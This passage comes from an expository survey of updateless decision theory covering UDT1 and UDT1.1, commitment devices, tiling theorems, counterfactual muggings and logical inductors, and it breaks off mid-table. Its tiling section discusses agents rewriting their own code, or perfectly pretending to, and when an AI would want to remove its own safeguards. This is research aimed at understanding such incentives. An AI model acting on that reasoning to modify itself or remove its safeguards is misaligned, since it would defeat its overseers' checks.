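Two mappings tie for best, so the agent needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first one listed. Both copies have the same list and the same rule, so both pick "A on 1, B on 2". Copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and each gets $10. If each copy broke the tie by flipping its own coin, they would choose the same option half the time.

The first version has this fault even without a tie. Suppose the copies get $20 each for "A on 1, B on 2" and $10 each for the reverse. One mapping is now clearly best, but an agent that considers only its output on input 1 still has to guess which output on input 2 goes with it. An agent that rates whole mappings doesn't have to guess, because each mapping specifies both outputs.

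The repair relies on the copies having the same code and the same preferences. Agents that differ in both have no common list to choose from and no shared ranking. Wei Dai thought the example was a bad sign for such agents. If reasoning about logical links can't always get an agent to coordinate even with its own copies, it may also fail to bring different agents to a fair outcome.

### McAllister's formula

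McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions in a common notation, using Wei Dai's names for them, UDT1 and UDT1.1. In UDT1.1, the agent gives each mapping the score

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

Here *f* is one of the input-output mappings that the agent might be implementing. *E* is a sequence of execution histories ⟨*E*₁, *E*₂, …⟩, one for each program on the agent's list, and the sum runs over all such sequences. *M* is the mathematical intuition, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that every program *P*ᵢ would run as *E*ᵢ describes if the agent implemented *f*. For each *f*, these probabilities add up to one. *U*(*E*) is the utility of having the programs run that way. The agent finds the mapping *f*\* with the highest score and, on receiving X, returns *f*\*(X).

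UDT1 uses the same utility function, but its *M* takes an input, an output and a sequence of histories. The agent therefore supposes only that it returns a certain output on a certain input, whereas in UDT1.1 it supposes that it implements a certain mapping from inputs to outputs. The example with two copies has a single world-program with four possible histories. If *U* counts the money both copies receive, the two mappings that send the copies to different options score 20 and the other two score 0.

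*U* applies to the histories of whole worlds, so it can't represent a wish for the money to go to *this* copy and not the other. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Wei Dai listed this among the theory's unsolved problems, because people seem to care especially about themselves.

The formula closely resembles Meacham's score for comprehensive strategies. As McAllister points out, computing it requires no input. The agent could find *f*\* before observing anything, and if it remembered the result, it would never have to calculate an expected utility again. It would then look much like an agent that had committed to a plan at the start. But it would do just as well to recompute *f*\* each time it receives X, because the calculation ignores X and always gives the same answer.

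Nobody could run this calculation for a realistic agent. With two possible outputs and ten inputs there are 1,024 mappings, and with a hundred inputs there are more than 10³⁰. Wei Dai had already said that he described the first version as a brute-force search only for simplicity. Both versions define which choice is correct but leave open how an agent with limited time should find it.

### The creator's lookup table

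In the discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai offered a more intuitive picture of such an agent. With enough time and computing power, its creator would have written a table of the best output for every input the agent could receive. When the agent receives X, it works out what its creator would have entered for X and returns that. In the mugging, the creator would have entered "pay" for heads, so the agent pays.

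Wei Dai arrived at this picture while puzzling over a different case, in which two people each design an AI and the AIs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Wei Dai thought the designers would themselves defect and would therefore want their AIs to defect, even if that took a special exception in the code. He wanted an algorithm that needed no exceptions, and "do what my creator would want me to do" seemed to be one. He left open how this rule was related to the theory in his post.

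The answer depends on how the creator makes decisions. Another participant asked about a predictor that had made its forecast before the creator wrote any code. A creator who follows CDT would then enter "refuse", for the same reason that a CDT agent declines to bind itself once the predictor has copied it. Wei Dai agreed that the agent would refuse. The algorithm in the original post would still pay if the forecast is logically linked to its choice, whichever came first. The lookup table therefore matches UDT only if the creator already chooses roughly as UDT recommends. One critic added that human creators run on brains, not on a decision theory, so a good design shouldn't depend on which theory the creator was running. Wei Dai answered that he was exploring the idea's implications, not claiming it was good design.

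### What Wei Dai left open

Both versions depend heavily on the mathematical intuition, but Wei Dai did not explain how to build one. He assumed that the agent has a subroutine that produces the right kind of estimate, and he called even the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder. The problem is harder than ordinary ignorance about arithmetic because S is a definite program that returns one particular output on input X. Supposing that it returns anything else means supposing something mathematically false, and the subroutine must still estimate what would follow. Attempts to build such a subroutine began almost at once and are part of the history of logical uncertainty.

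Even simple cases can depend on the agent's mathematical intuition. AlephNeil held that a UDT agent would smoke in the lesion case, because in Wei Dai's framework the agent has full control over what S is, so a lesion can't have written part of S beforehand. One reader liked the summary but felt that recasting the problem to get the correct answer was "like cheating". The complaint is reasonable, because McAllister's definitions allow a mathematical intuition that links the agent's output to the lesion, in which case the agent would abstain, as well as one that doesn't, in which case it would smoke.

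The other missing part is the prior, the weights on the world-programs. Wei Dai counted these weights among the agent's preferences, and he listed translating human preferences faithfully into preferences about programs as a second major open problem. As a default, he suggested that an agent should have preferences over all mathematical structures, because nobody can rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that they all physically exist. A participant in the discussion of cousin_it's post preferred to keep any such universal prior out of the theory, since the theory can use any prior it is given. The small examples specify their own priors, such as a fair coin or equally likely orders of drawing.

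In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (December 2009), Wei Dai asked what the weights could mean. They might be beliefs about which possible world is the real one. If all possible worlds are real, they might be beliefs about which one the agent is in, or measures of how real each world is or how much the agent cares about it. Every reading seemed to him to make the weights arbitrary. A prior should represent complete ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information. For example, one common proposal weights each world-history by the chance that a universal computer fed with random input would produce it, which favours one universal computer over others. He leaned towards treating the weights as measures of how much the agent cares, since people may care about arbitrary things.

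One commenter asked why, in that case, he shouldn't care most about worlds in which everything goes his way. Wei Dai replied that this presumably wasn't the commenter's actual prior. He asked whether the commenter would put all his money into lottery tickets if shown a proof that all possible worlds are real, and suggested that if not, the commenter must already care more about simple worlds. This explains why people don't adopt wishful priors, but it doesn't tell a designer how to choose between two priors that people might sincerely hold. Wei Dai seems to have become less comfortable with an arbitrary choice of prior. In the 2023 discussion under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he said it would be "pretty unsatisfying" if a rival approach's prior turned out to be merely subjective.

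For an updateful agent, a poor prior matters less as evidence comes in. The same is true for an updateless agent in cases like the urn, but not in the mugging. With Wei Dai's figures and a perfect predictor, the updateless agent pays on heads only if its prior probability of tails was above about 1%, and seeing the coin land heads doesn't change that prior.

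## Whether an updateless agent has any use for a commitment device

People use commitment devices because they expect to do better if they restrict their future choices. A short argument suggests that an agent that follows UDT can never expect this.

### The argument that it has none

A commitment device that removes options leaves an updateless agent with only some of its policies. The best of these cannot have higher expected utility under the agent's prior than the best policy overall, which the agent already follows. The device therefore has no value to the agent if that policy is still available, and does harm if it is not.

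Devices that penalize options instead of removing them don't help an updateless agent either. The $1,000 forfeit in Nesov's contract lowers the value of refusing from $100 to −$400 and leaves the value of paying at $5,050. A penalty never raises the value of any policy, so it cannot raise the value of the best one.

The argument does not carry over to updateful agents, because they do not act on the policy with the highest V. These are the values in the counterfactual mugging, by the agent's beliefs before the toss:

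| | Without the device | Bound to pay on heads | Value of the device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Updateful agent | $100 | $5,050 | $4,950 |
| Updateless agent | $5,050 | $5,050 | $0 |

(For a CDT agent, the first row holds only if the offer comes before the predictor examines it.)

The updateless agent in Nesov's story pays without ever having committed to pay. It signed no contract, edited no code and made no resolution before the coin landed. A predictor expects the agent to pay because it has worked through the agent's reasoning, not because it has found evidence of an earlier promise. Some writers still regard following UDT as one large commitment, but it would have to be one the agent made at no particular time.

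Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, turned the argument into a small theorem about self-modification. They allow a policy to include acts by which the agent rewrites its own later behaviour. For each such policy they construct a twin, in which the agent only pretends to rewrite itself and then does whatever the rewriting would have forced it to do. For example, a robot might pretend to take a soldering iron to its own circuits, so well that no onlooker could tell. Their assumption, called Policy Fairness, is that a policy and its twin always have the same expected utility. For every self-modifying policy there is then an equally good one without self-modification, so an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, as in UDT1.1, never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

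The pretence limits what the theorem establishes. If onlookers react to the sight of the soldering, they react the same way to the twin that only pretends to do it. So actual rewiring has no advantage over a perfect pretence followed by the same behaviour. The theorem leaves open whether the agent would do as well if it did nothing that onlookers could see.

### Where the premises fail

Suppose the predictor is a clerk who cannot read the agent's program. He checks a register of contracts and predicts that everyone with a contract on file will pay and everyone else will refuse. Without a contract, an updateless agent gets an unfavourable forecast whatever its policy is. Paying on heads is then worth $50 and refusing is worth $100, so it refuses. With Nesov's contract on file, it can expect $5,050. The contract is therefore worth $4,950 to it, as much as to an updateful agent, and if it can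 sign before the toss, signing is part of its best policy.

The contract makes the clerk expect payment, but it can do this only because it also ensures that the agent will pay. Once the clerk expects payment, refusing is worth $5,100 to the agent and paying is worth $5,050. Without a forfeit in the contract, the agent would therefore refuse, whether or not it was updateless, and a clerk who accepted such contracts would be wrong about every agent of this kind.

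Most predictors would know more about the agent than the clerk does and less than Nesov's predictor. Suppose an agent with a policy of paying but no contract has a probability *r* of a favourable forecast, while an agent that would refuse has zero probability of one. Paying is then worth 50 + 5,000*r* dollars. At *r* = 0.9 this is $4,550, which is $500 less than at *r* = 1, so a contract that every predictor can read is worth $500. The contract loses its value as *r* approaches 1. An agent might also raise *r* by publishing its source code, if others can understand it. Publishing the code would not be a commitment, because it doesn't remove or penalize any option.

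A commitment device can also be worth having because someone rewards agents just for having it. If an eccentric gives $20 to anyone who has signed a contract, regardless of what it says or what the signer does later, an updateless agent will sign one. The contract does neither job of commitment and is valuable only for the reward. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases as unfair. In their view, a fair decision problem can punish an agent for walking east, since it could have walked another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Any theorem of this kind needs some such assumption, because the environment could otherwise punish agents for leaving themselves unmodified. The exclusion seems reasonable for comparing theories, but a real agent may still be offered such a reward.

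Policy Fairness can fail without any eccentric if the agent treats its choices as evidence about other people's. Suppose that on Friday it will play a prisoner's dilemma with a stranger. Each gets $30 if both cooperate and $10 if both defect, and a lone defector gets $40 while the other gets nothing. On Monday the two still think very much alike, so if the agent binds itself to cooperate, it can be 90% confident that the stranger is doing the same. Binding itself therefore has an expected value of $27. By Friday they have grown apart, and the agent's choice is little evidence of the stranger's, so it gives the stranger a 50% chance of cooperating whatever it does. Cooperating is then worth $15 and defecting $25. Binding on Monday is better than either, even though the agent acts in the game just as it would if it cooperated unbound. The device is useful because it lets the agent settle its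 choice while that choice is still strong evidence about the stranger's. It is unclear how often real decisions have this structure, but UDT does not rule it out.

The no-value argument also assumes that the agent carries out its best policy. Suppose it has a 10% chance of weakening and keeping its money when it sees heads, and the predictor's simulation of it has the same chance of weakening. Its policy of paying is then worth $4,455, and a device that removed the weakness would be worth $495. The device is still useful here for its first job, fixing the agent's own act. In the mugging, removing the weakness helps only because the predictor's forecast depends on it. If the predictor overlooked the weakness and was sure of payment, the device would cost the agent $5 in expectation, since an occasional lapse saves money. When the lapse itself does the damage, the device can help even without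 a predictor, as with the drinker in Meacham's example who would do well to stay away from the bar.

No human being is fully updateless. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, considers whether a person should try to follow UDT and warns that people cannot commit themselves to it permanently and have to allow for being tempted to defect later. Ordinary contracts and deadlines therefore keep much of their value for people, even if UDT is right.

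The remaining premise concerns the prior. The agent's builder might mistype a number, so that the prior gives tails a probability of 0.5% instead of 50% and leaves the agent no way to learn otherwise. By this prior, paying on heads is worth $50.50 and refusing is worth $100, so the agent refuses. A device that bound the agent to pay would do both jobs of commitment, since it would fix the act and so improve the forecast. The device would be worth $4,950 by the prior the builder meant to enter but −$49.50 by the prior the agent has, so an agent that follows UDT to the letter will turn it down.

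Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that an agent can have this problem even from its own point of view, although its prior is by definition what it believes. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than her own, or expect her later beliefs to be more accurate than her present ones, as long as she does not yet know in detail what those beliefs are. An agent in Alice's position might well want something to restrain it from acting on its prior. A better prior would be a better remedy, but UDT contains no procedure for replacing a prior.

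### Agents that become updateless late

An agent need not be updateless from the start. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile enough actuators could in principle change its own source code. An updateful agent that expects to meet predictors might therefore turn itself into an updateless one. But it would compare possible successors using its beliefs at that moment, and it has no evident reason to make the successor disregard what the agent already knew.

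Suppose an EDT agent converts itself at noon on Monday, and from then on follows the policy that looks best given its beliefs at that moment. On Tuesday, the predictor tosses a coin and plays the usual game. The agent gave heads and tails equal chances at noon on Monday, so it pays on heads, as an agent that had always been updateless would.

Now suppose that the predictor tossed the coin on Sunday and the agent saw it land heads, but the agent first hears of the game on Tuesday. Its Monday-noon beliefs give tails zero probability, so by those beliefs paying leaves it with nothing and refusing leaves it with $100. It refuses. An agent that has been updateless all along, with a prior from before Sunday, still pays. If the coin landed on Sunday but the agent did not see it until Tuesday, both agents pay, because the decision depends on when the agent learns the result.

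*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* defends the converted agent's behaviour, using a slightly different game. If a coin lands tails, the agent may take $10. If it lands heads, the agent gets $1,000, but only if it would have refused the $10 on tails. Before the toss, refusing has an expected value of $500 and taking has an expected value of $5, so an agent that expected the game would rewrite itself to refuse. But according to the essay, someone who first learns that the coin landed tails and then hears of the offer seems to do best by taking the $10. Powerful agents would make themselves updateless for future decisions, but the essay finds no strong reason for them to undo updates they have already made.

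A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code may still not make the commitments that would benefit it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes blackmailers who study an agent's original source code to predict whether it would give in. The agent considers rewriting itself to refuse all their demands. It reasons that this decision has no causal influence on what another instance of the original code would decide, so the change would not protect it, and it leaves its code alone. If it had reasoned that every instance of the original code would make the same change, it would have rewritten itself, and the blackmailers would have foreseen this and gone elsewhere. The paper concludes that self-modifying systems close to CDT would not arrive at a satisfactory procedure, and that EDT is unstable in a similar way.

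Once an agent has converted to updatelessness, the no-value argument applies to it, with its beliefs at conversion as the prior. An agent that converted at noon on Monday has no use for a device that would make it pay on Sunday's coin, because given its beliefs at that time, the device would cost it $100. An agent that was always updateless has no use for the device either, because it pays anyway. So two agents can both have no use for commitment devices and still disagree about what to do.

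If agents with other decision theories rewrote themselves to follow UDT, they would choose to convert late and keep everything they had learned so far. This weakens a popular argument for UDT, which *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* rejects. The argument is that if these agents would adopt UDT themselves, their designers should have given it to them from the start. The essay adds that a UDT agent with a very broad prior would make sacrifices for the sake of possible worlds that its designers already know aren't real. It recommends that agents keep updating at least until they know what their designers know.

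That is a good objection to a prior that leaves out the designers' knowledge, but it counts less clearly against an agent that is updateless from the first moment it runs. A designer who finishes the agent on Saturday believes that Sunday's coin has an even chance of landing tails. Given that belief, an agent that will pay on heads is the better one to build.

A person has no designer whose beliefs could serve as the prior. DiGiovanni grants that it may be reasonable to convince oneself of updatelessness ahead of time to get better results. He denies that this justifies acting as if one had done so when there was no earlier time to do it. For example, people sometimes defend a view about how to reason from their own existence by appealing to what they would have wanted beforehand, even though they did not exist then. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* gives compatible advice, which is that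 a person who means to follow UDT should use fairly recent beliefs as the prior, perhaps everything they knew when they decided to follow it.

### Whether a theory should recommend itself

In 2024, Martín Soto and Sylvester Kollin discussed whether having no use for commitments is a mark of a good decision theory. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto had described CDT and EDT as dynamically unstable because their agents want to commit to paying but don't pay if they haven't committed. Kollin objected that a sophisticated chooser also refuses to pay, yet counts as dynamically consistent in the philosophers' sense.

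Wei Dai proposed self-endorsement as a clearer test, which the sophisticated chooser fails. Soto then explained that he called a theory stable if it does not need commitments. He took this to be equivalent to saying that the theory and its resolute version always lead to the same acts. Kollin answered that this sounded question-begging, and asked whether instability in that sense is a defect.

Kollin's charge seems fair against the second definition. If stability means acting as a resolute agent would, sophisticated choice is unstable only because it is not resolute, and a defender of sophisticated choice will not count that as a fault. The two definitions are also not quite equivalent, because an updateless agent that deals with the clerk acts just as its resolute version would but still needs a contract.

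Wei Dai's test is harder to dismiss because the agent judges by its own theory. But the result depends on when the agent takes the test. A sophisticated chooser would switch before it sees the coin, but once it has seen heads, it has no reason to become an agent that hands over $100. A defender of sophisticated choice can ask why the earlier answer should count for more. An updateless agent gives the same answer at both times because its prior does not change.

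For that reason, passing the test may not be much of an achievement. Nesov remarked in an early discussion that UDT is consistent almost by definition, and that it specifies little about an agent's preferences or how to choose the strategy. Some absurd rules also pass. An agent that always takes the alphabetically first option will keep this rule if the options are "keep" and "switch". Self-endorsement may be a reasonable requirement for a theory, but it cannot be the only one.

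Philosophers had discussed a closely related property for decades. Kollin pointed Wei Dai to work on self-recommendation by Brian Skyrms (1982) and Richard Pettigrew (2023), and to Meacham's paper on binding. In Pettigrew's definition, a theory is self-recommending if an agent who uses it to choose among theories is permitted to choose that same theory. This is slightly weaker than Wei Dai's test, because an agent might still switch from a self-recommending theory to a rival that it rates as equally good. Kollin had been considering how to extend Pettigrew's work to theories of choice over time. He thought it unclear whether sophisticated and resolute choice are self-recommending, and suspected that the answer depends on how one interprets them, though he agreed that sophisticated choice may undermine itself.

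### The search for a proof

Writers on UDT had long assumed that an agent following the theory would keep following it. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* answers an imagined critic who says that any agent that updates will have an incentive to modify itself into one that does not. Demski replies that he knows of no tiling theorem for UDT. A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it in its later self or in a successor. Without such a theorem, he says, it is only a conjecture that an agent following UDT would not modify itself. He expects that an agent with a broad prior would probably do so out of ignorance.

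In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski then invited applicants to work with him for ten hours a week, from January to April, to develop theories in the spirit of UDT and try to prove that they tile. *Understanding Trust* presented its results as mathematical sketches in March 2025, in the hope that such theorems could eventually help to show when an AI system would have no motive to remove its own safeguards.

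"Updateless Decision Theory and the Need for Commitments" treats the theorem about UDT1.1 as insufficient, because an agent that settles its whole policy in one calculation has no later decision left to trust, and no realistic agent could plan everything in advance. The paper seeks a result for an agent that trusts its later self without being able to predict what that self will do. It therefore returns to UDT1, in which the agent may be unsure how it will respond to other observations.

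Wei Dai found that UDT1 can fail to coordinate with itself, and Demski and colleagues give an example with two buttons. An agent chooses between red and green, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that its other self picks red is above two thirds, red has the higher expected payoff, and both selves may settle on red. Such an agent would accept a device that locked both choices to green.

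Their second theorem rules out such traps by assuming that whenever a complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each act in that policy also looks at least as good to the agent as the act it would otherwise choose. Under this assumption and Policy Fairness, an agent following UDT1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. They regard this result as weak too, since it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

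In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own procedure. Suppose that on Monday the agent could edit its code so that it will pay if Tuesday's coin lands heads. A fairness assumption about single acts implies that the edit has the same value as pretending to make the edit and paying on heads anyway. This cannot be worth more than the best combination of a Monday act that leaves the code alone and a Tuesday act. The agent does not know what it will do on Tuesday, but it knows it will choose by UDT1, and it expects that choice to be at least as valuable as the Tuesday part of the best combination. Leaving the code alone is therefore worth at least as much as editing it.

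This is closer to what Demski and colleagues wanted, but it depends on strong conditions. Each self-modification may fix only one later act and may not force further modifications. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is, which they compare to knowing the quality of one's next chess move before finding the move. They suspect that the limits on self-modification can be loosened a good deal, but not removed. An agent that changes itself permanently can never learn from experience whether the change was good, because at any finite time it will not yet have seen all the consequences.

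The theorems also don't resolve Demski's earlier worry about broad priors. Policy Fairness compares policies by the agent's own expectations, so it is an assumption about the agent's beliefs, and a broad prior may violate it. Suppose the prior gives a 1% chance to a world in which somebody pays $10,000 to any agent that edits its own code, whatever the edit does. An otherwise pointless edit then has an expected value of $100, and the agent will make it unless it has a better use for the opportunity. A prior that gives weight to many strange possibilities may well include some like this one.

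A later draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to relax the condition that the agent knows the value of its later choice. It argues that if the agent underestimates this value by at most ε, and the other conditions hold, then a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. It then describes a learning agent whose average error shrinks towards zero over time, so that any preference for modifying itself also shrinks on average. Such an agent could still want to rewrite itself on particular occasions, most plausibly early on, when its estimates are poor. The draft is unsigned and apparently unreviewed, so its proofs are provisional. It also keeps the fairness assumption and the restriction to modifications that fix a single act.

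## First attempts to handle logical facts, 2009 to 2018

The cases so far involve facts that an agent learns by observing something, such as how a coin landed. Agents also learn by thinking. An agent may accept every axiom of arithmetic and still not know whether the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even. Uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows is called logical uncertainty. Wei Dai's original algorithm left it to a subroutine that he did not know how to build, and between 2009 and 2018 people tried several ways to handle it.

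### The mugging with a logical coin

In 2009, soon after Nesov told his story, participants on LessWrong replaced its coin with a digit of pi. The predictor works out the 10,000th decimal digit and asks the agent for $100 if it is even. If the digit is odd, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even.

An agent that has not computed the digit gives each case a probability of one half, so paying has an expected value of $5,050 and refusing $100, as with the coin. The digit is 8. An agent that computes it first gives the odd case zero probability and refuses, because it expects to end with $100 if it refuses and nothing if it pays. An agent that computes the digit but still decides using its earlier probabilities pays.

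UDT as Wei Dai set it out does not clearly settle which of these agents is right. A UDT agent handles a coin toss by ranking policies before it looks at its input, which includes the result of the toss. But it may compute the digit without any input, while working out which policy is best, and an agent with unlimited computing power has a prior in which the digit is already certain to be even. Logical updatelessness means judging policies by the beliefs an agent held before it worked out a logical fact, when it was a less capable reasoner.

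The branch with the reward is also hard to reason about because, unlike a coin landing the other way, an odd 10,000th digit contradicts arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Anything follows from a contradiction, so logic alone cannot determine what would have happened. In their example, a program always chooses Low, which is worth 1, when it could have chosen Med for 2 or High for 3. A second program looks for proofs about where each option leads, starting with the best outcome, and happens to examine Med before High. Because it can prove that the first program never chooses Med, it can also prove that choosing Med would yield 3, and it reports Med as the best choice. Soares and Fallenstein note that the fault disappears when such a procedure evaluates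 its own choices, but they knew of no general method for reasoning about counterpossibles.

If the game uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, the predictor must also work out what the agent would have done had that digit been even. Suppose the agent's program computes the digit, pays if it is odd and refuses if it is even. If the predictor runs the program unedited, it returns "pay", because the digit is odd. One early suggestion was to edit the program first, replacing the result of the calculation with "even". The program then returns "refuse", and the agent gets no reward. This works well if the calculation sits in one place in the code. It is much less clear what to edit if the calculation is spread through the program, or if the predictor must work out what the agent would do if the number 1 were even.

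If the predictor works by running an edited copy of the agent, an agent that computes an even digit might be that copy, and its calculation would then be wrong. It could pay because it doubts its own code, without believing that arithmetic could have been different.

### A weak agent that writes a strong one

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) came out of a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, and describes the conflict using two agents. A weak agent cannot compute the digit, so it pays, while a strong agent finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 and refuses. If the weak agent has to write the program of a strong agent that will play the game on its behalf, it will write one that pays, because by its own beliefs paying is worth $5,050 and refusing is worth $100. An agent whose computing power grows with time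 starts as the weak agent and becomes the strong one, so while it is weak it would want to bind its later self.

Even so, the strong agent should be able to use the digit. Suppose someone offers a plain bet in which the agent says whether the digit is even, winning $100 if it is right and losing $100 if it is wrong. By the weak agent's beliefs, each answer is worth $0. A program that computes the digit and then answers is worth $100, and the weak agent can know this without knowing the digit. So the same early beliefs favour using the digit in the bet and disregarding it in the mugging. The agent therefore needs to choose a policy for how it will respond to the digit.

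The workshop's proposal gives the agent a prior over mathematical theories, including inconsistent ones. One theory might be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, with the added axiom that the digit is even, and another might add the axiom that it is odd. One of the two is inconsistent and proves every statement. However, the agent samples proofs at random, with probabilities that depend on their length, and a proof that exploits the contradiction has to work out the digit first, so it is presumably long and carries little weight. To evaluate a program *B*, the agent averages the values of *u* in sampled proofs of the form "if the agent runs *B*, its utility is *u*". It then runs the program with the highest average. Because it chooses a program and not an act, it can choose one that computes the digit when that is useful. Wei Dai had already proposed choosing a program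 in this way, under the name UDT2. The workshop notes call this version UDT1.5, to avoid using a whole number for a proposal that might turn out to be wrong.

Somebody has to choose the weights on these theories, as with the prior over worlds. If the strong agent must always act on the weak agent's prior, it must also keep paying even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Some participants in the early discussion doubted that an agent should make sacrifices for the sake of a world in which 2 + 2 = 5.

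### Probabilities that improve with thinking

Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Nobody can work that out, but a sensible person would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, since it requires certainty about everything that follows from one's axioms.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal mathematical language and refines these probabilities over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day,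 so at 50% anyone can buy a share from the reasoner, or sell it one, for 50 cents. The traders are programs that must run reasonably fast (in polynomial time). The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose that no trader could compute an endless series of digits in time, that about half the digits were even, and that the price of "this digit is even" stayed near 70%. A trader could then earn unlimited money by selling shares on every digit. A logical inductor's prices cannot be exploited this way, so they have to settle near 50%. If some trader can compute the digits, it will profit until the prices are close to 0% or 100%. The probabilities therefore reflect statistical patterns first and calculations later, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that theorems can receive high probabilities before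 they are proved. The probabilities may be very poor on early days, but in the limit they are coherent. For example, a sentence ends up no more probable than any sentence it implies.

This gives an agent usable beliefs about digits but does not make it updateless. A Bayesian's beliefs consist of a prior and some evidence, so the agent can return to the prior by setting the evidence aside. According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a logical inductor has no such prior to return to. Its beliefs on day *n* are the outcome of *n* days of trading.

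The same work describes an agent that can take 5 or 10 units of value and knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, that a predictor does not know. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say 100 units, provided the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. An agent that has learned the bit always takes the 10, because there is no reward if the bit is 0, and if the bit is 1, its choice does not affect what the predictor expects it to do on 0. On average it gets 10. The policy of taking the 5 on 0 and the 10 on 1 is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 110 = 57.5, so the agent would like to commit to it before learning the bit. Similarly, people sometimes decline to answer a question even when they have nothing to hide, so that declining will not give them away when they do have something to hide.

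### Universal inductors

One attempt to supply the missing prior used a variant of the logical inductor that Benson-Tilsen calls a universal Garrabrant inductor in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*. A universal inductor runs without seeing any theorems, and its beliefs on each day form a proper probability distribution. Conditioning that distribution on the theorems of arithmetic produces something that behaves like a logical inductor for arithmetic. The distribution before conditioning therefore looks like a state of mathematical ignorance that an agent could return to.

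The attempt split the agent into a part that proves theorems and a part that selects a policy. A policy gives an act for every list of theorems that the first part might produce. The second part calculates each policy's expected utility under the universal inductor's distribution, without looking at the theorems, and selects the best. The agent then applies this policy to the theorems it has proved. The design resembles UDT1.1, with theorems in place of observations.

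Withholding theorems from a universal inductor fails on the logical mugging. Universal inductors assign higher probability to sequences with short descriptions, and a short program produces all the digits of pi. A sequence that matches pi for 9,999 digits and then departs from it needs a longer description, which must also specify the departure. A powerful universal inductor given the beginning of the sequence therefore predicts the true 10,000th digit, even without any theorems about pi. Withholding theorems creates uncertainty about which mathematical theory applies, but the mugging requires uncertainty about the result of a calculation. Only digits that are too hard for the inductor to compute stay uncertain, so this uncertainty depends on how much computing it has done.

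By 2018, this line of work had also raised doubts about whether logical updatelessness makes sense. Suppose a powerful universal inductor chooses its policy for the mugging. If it is nearly sure that the digit is odd, it adopts a policy of paying if the digit is even, since this costs it almost nothing in expectation and brings in $10,000. If it is nearly sure that the digit is even, it refuses and keeps its $100. Over many digits, half of them even, it never pays and averages $5,100, which is $50 more than it would get by always paying.

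A predictor could prevent this by forecasting what the agent would have done if its calculations had come out "even". To do that, it has to falsify the calculations, but a universal inductor's traders compute pi in many ways. Some use well-known algorithms, some use algorithms that nobody has invented yet, some estimate digits by random sampling, and some check themselves for signs of tampering. The predictor would have to falsify more and more of mathematics to make them all agree.

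If the predictor falsifies only the obvious calculations, the result depends on how the agent happens to think. Imagine two inductors that behave identically in reality, where the digit is odd. One relies on calculations the predictor overlooks, still concludes the digit is odd, and keeps the policy of paying. The other relies on calculations the predictor has changed, concludes the digit is even, and refuses. The predictor rewards only the first. This resembles rewarding an agent for being written in a particular programming language, which Demski and colleagues would exclude as unfair.

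These doubts have a good answer when the predictor does not yet know the digit. Suppose that nobody can learn anything about the digit today, but everyone can compute it tomorrow. Today the predictor estimates the probability *p* that the agent will hand over $1 if the digit turns out to be even. Tomorrow, if the digit is even, the agent may hand over the dollar. If it is odd, the agent receives $10 with probability *p*. An agent that is certain to pay can expect ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = $4.50, while one that is certain to refuse gets nothing. The predictor doesn't have to falsify any calculation, because it makes its estimate before it knows the digit. The doubts still apply when the predictor already knows the digit and has to imagine it being different.

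The same argument suggests that an agent should learn whatever the predictor holds fixed. Take a mugging on a bit, in which the agent pays $1 if the bit is 0 and gets $2 if the bit is 1 and it would have paid on 0. Before deciding, the agent can look at a second bit, the hint, which matches the first 75% of the time. An agent that ignores the hint and always pays expects ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = $0.50. An agent that pays only when the hint is 1 expects ½ × (¾ × 2 − ¼ × 1) = $0.625. Looking at the hint is therefore better, but only if the predictor leaves the hint unchanged when it works out what the agent would have done on the other value of the first bit. If the predictor changes the hint as well, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

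### The happy dance problem

Even without logical facts, it can be hard to say what it means to suppose that an agent follows a certain policy. The happy dance problem shows why. An agent may receive $1,000. If it does, it can perform an embarrassing dance that it would pay $100 to avoid. The dance has no effect on whether it gets the money. Suppose the agent's prior looks like this:

| Outcome | Probability | Value |
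| --- | --- | --- |
| No money | 50% | $0 |
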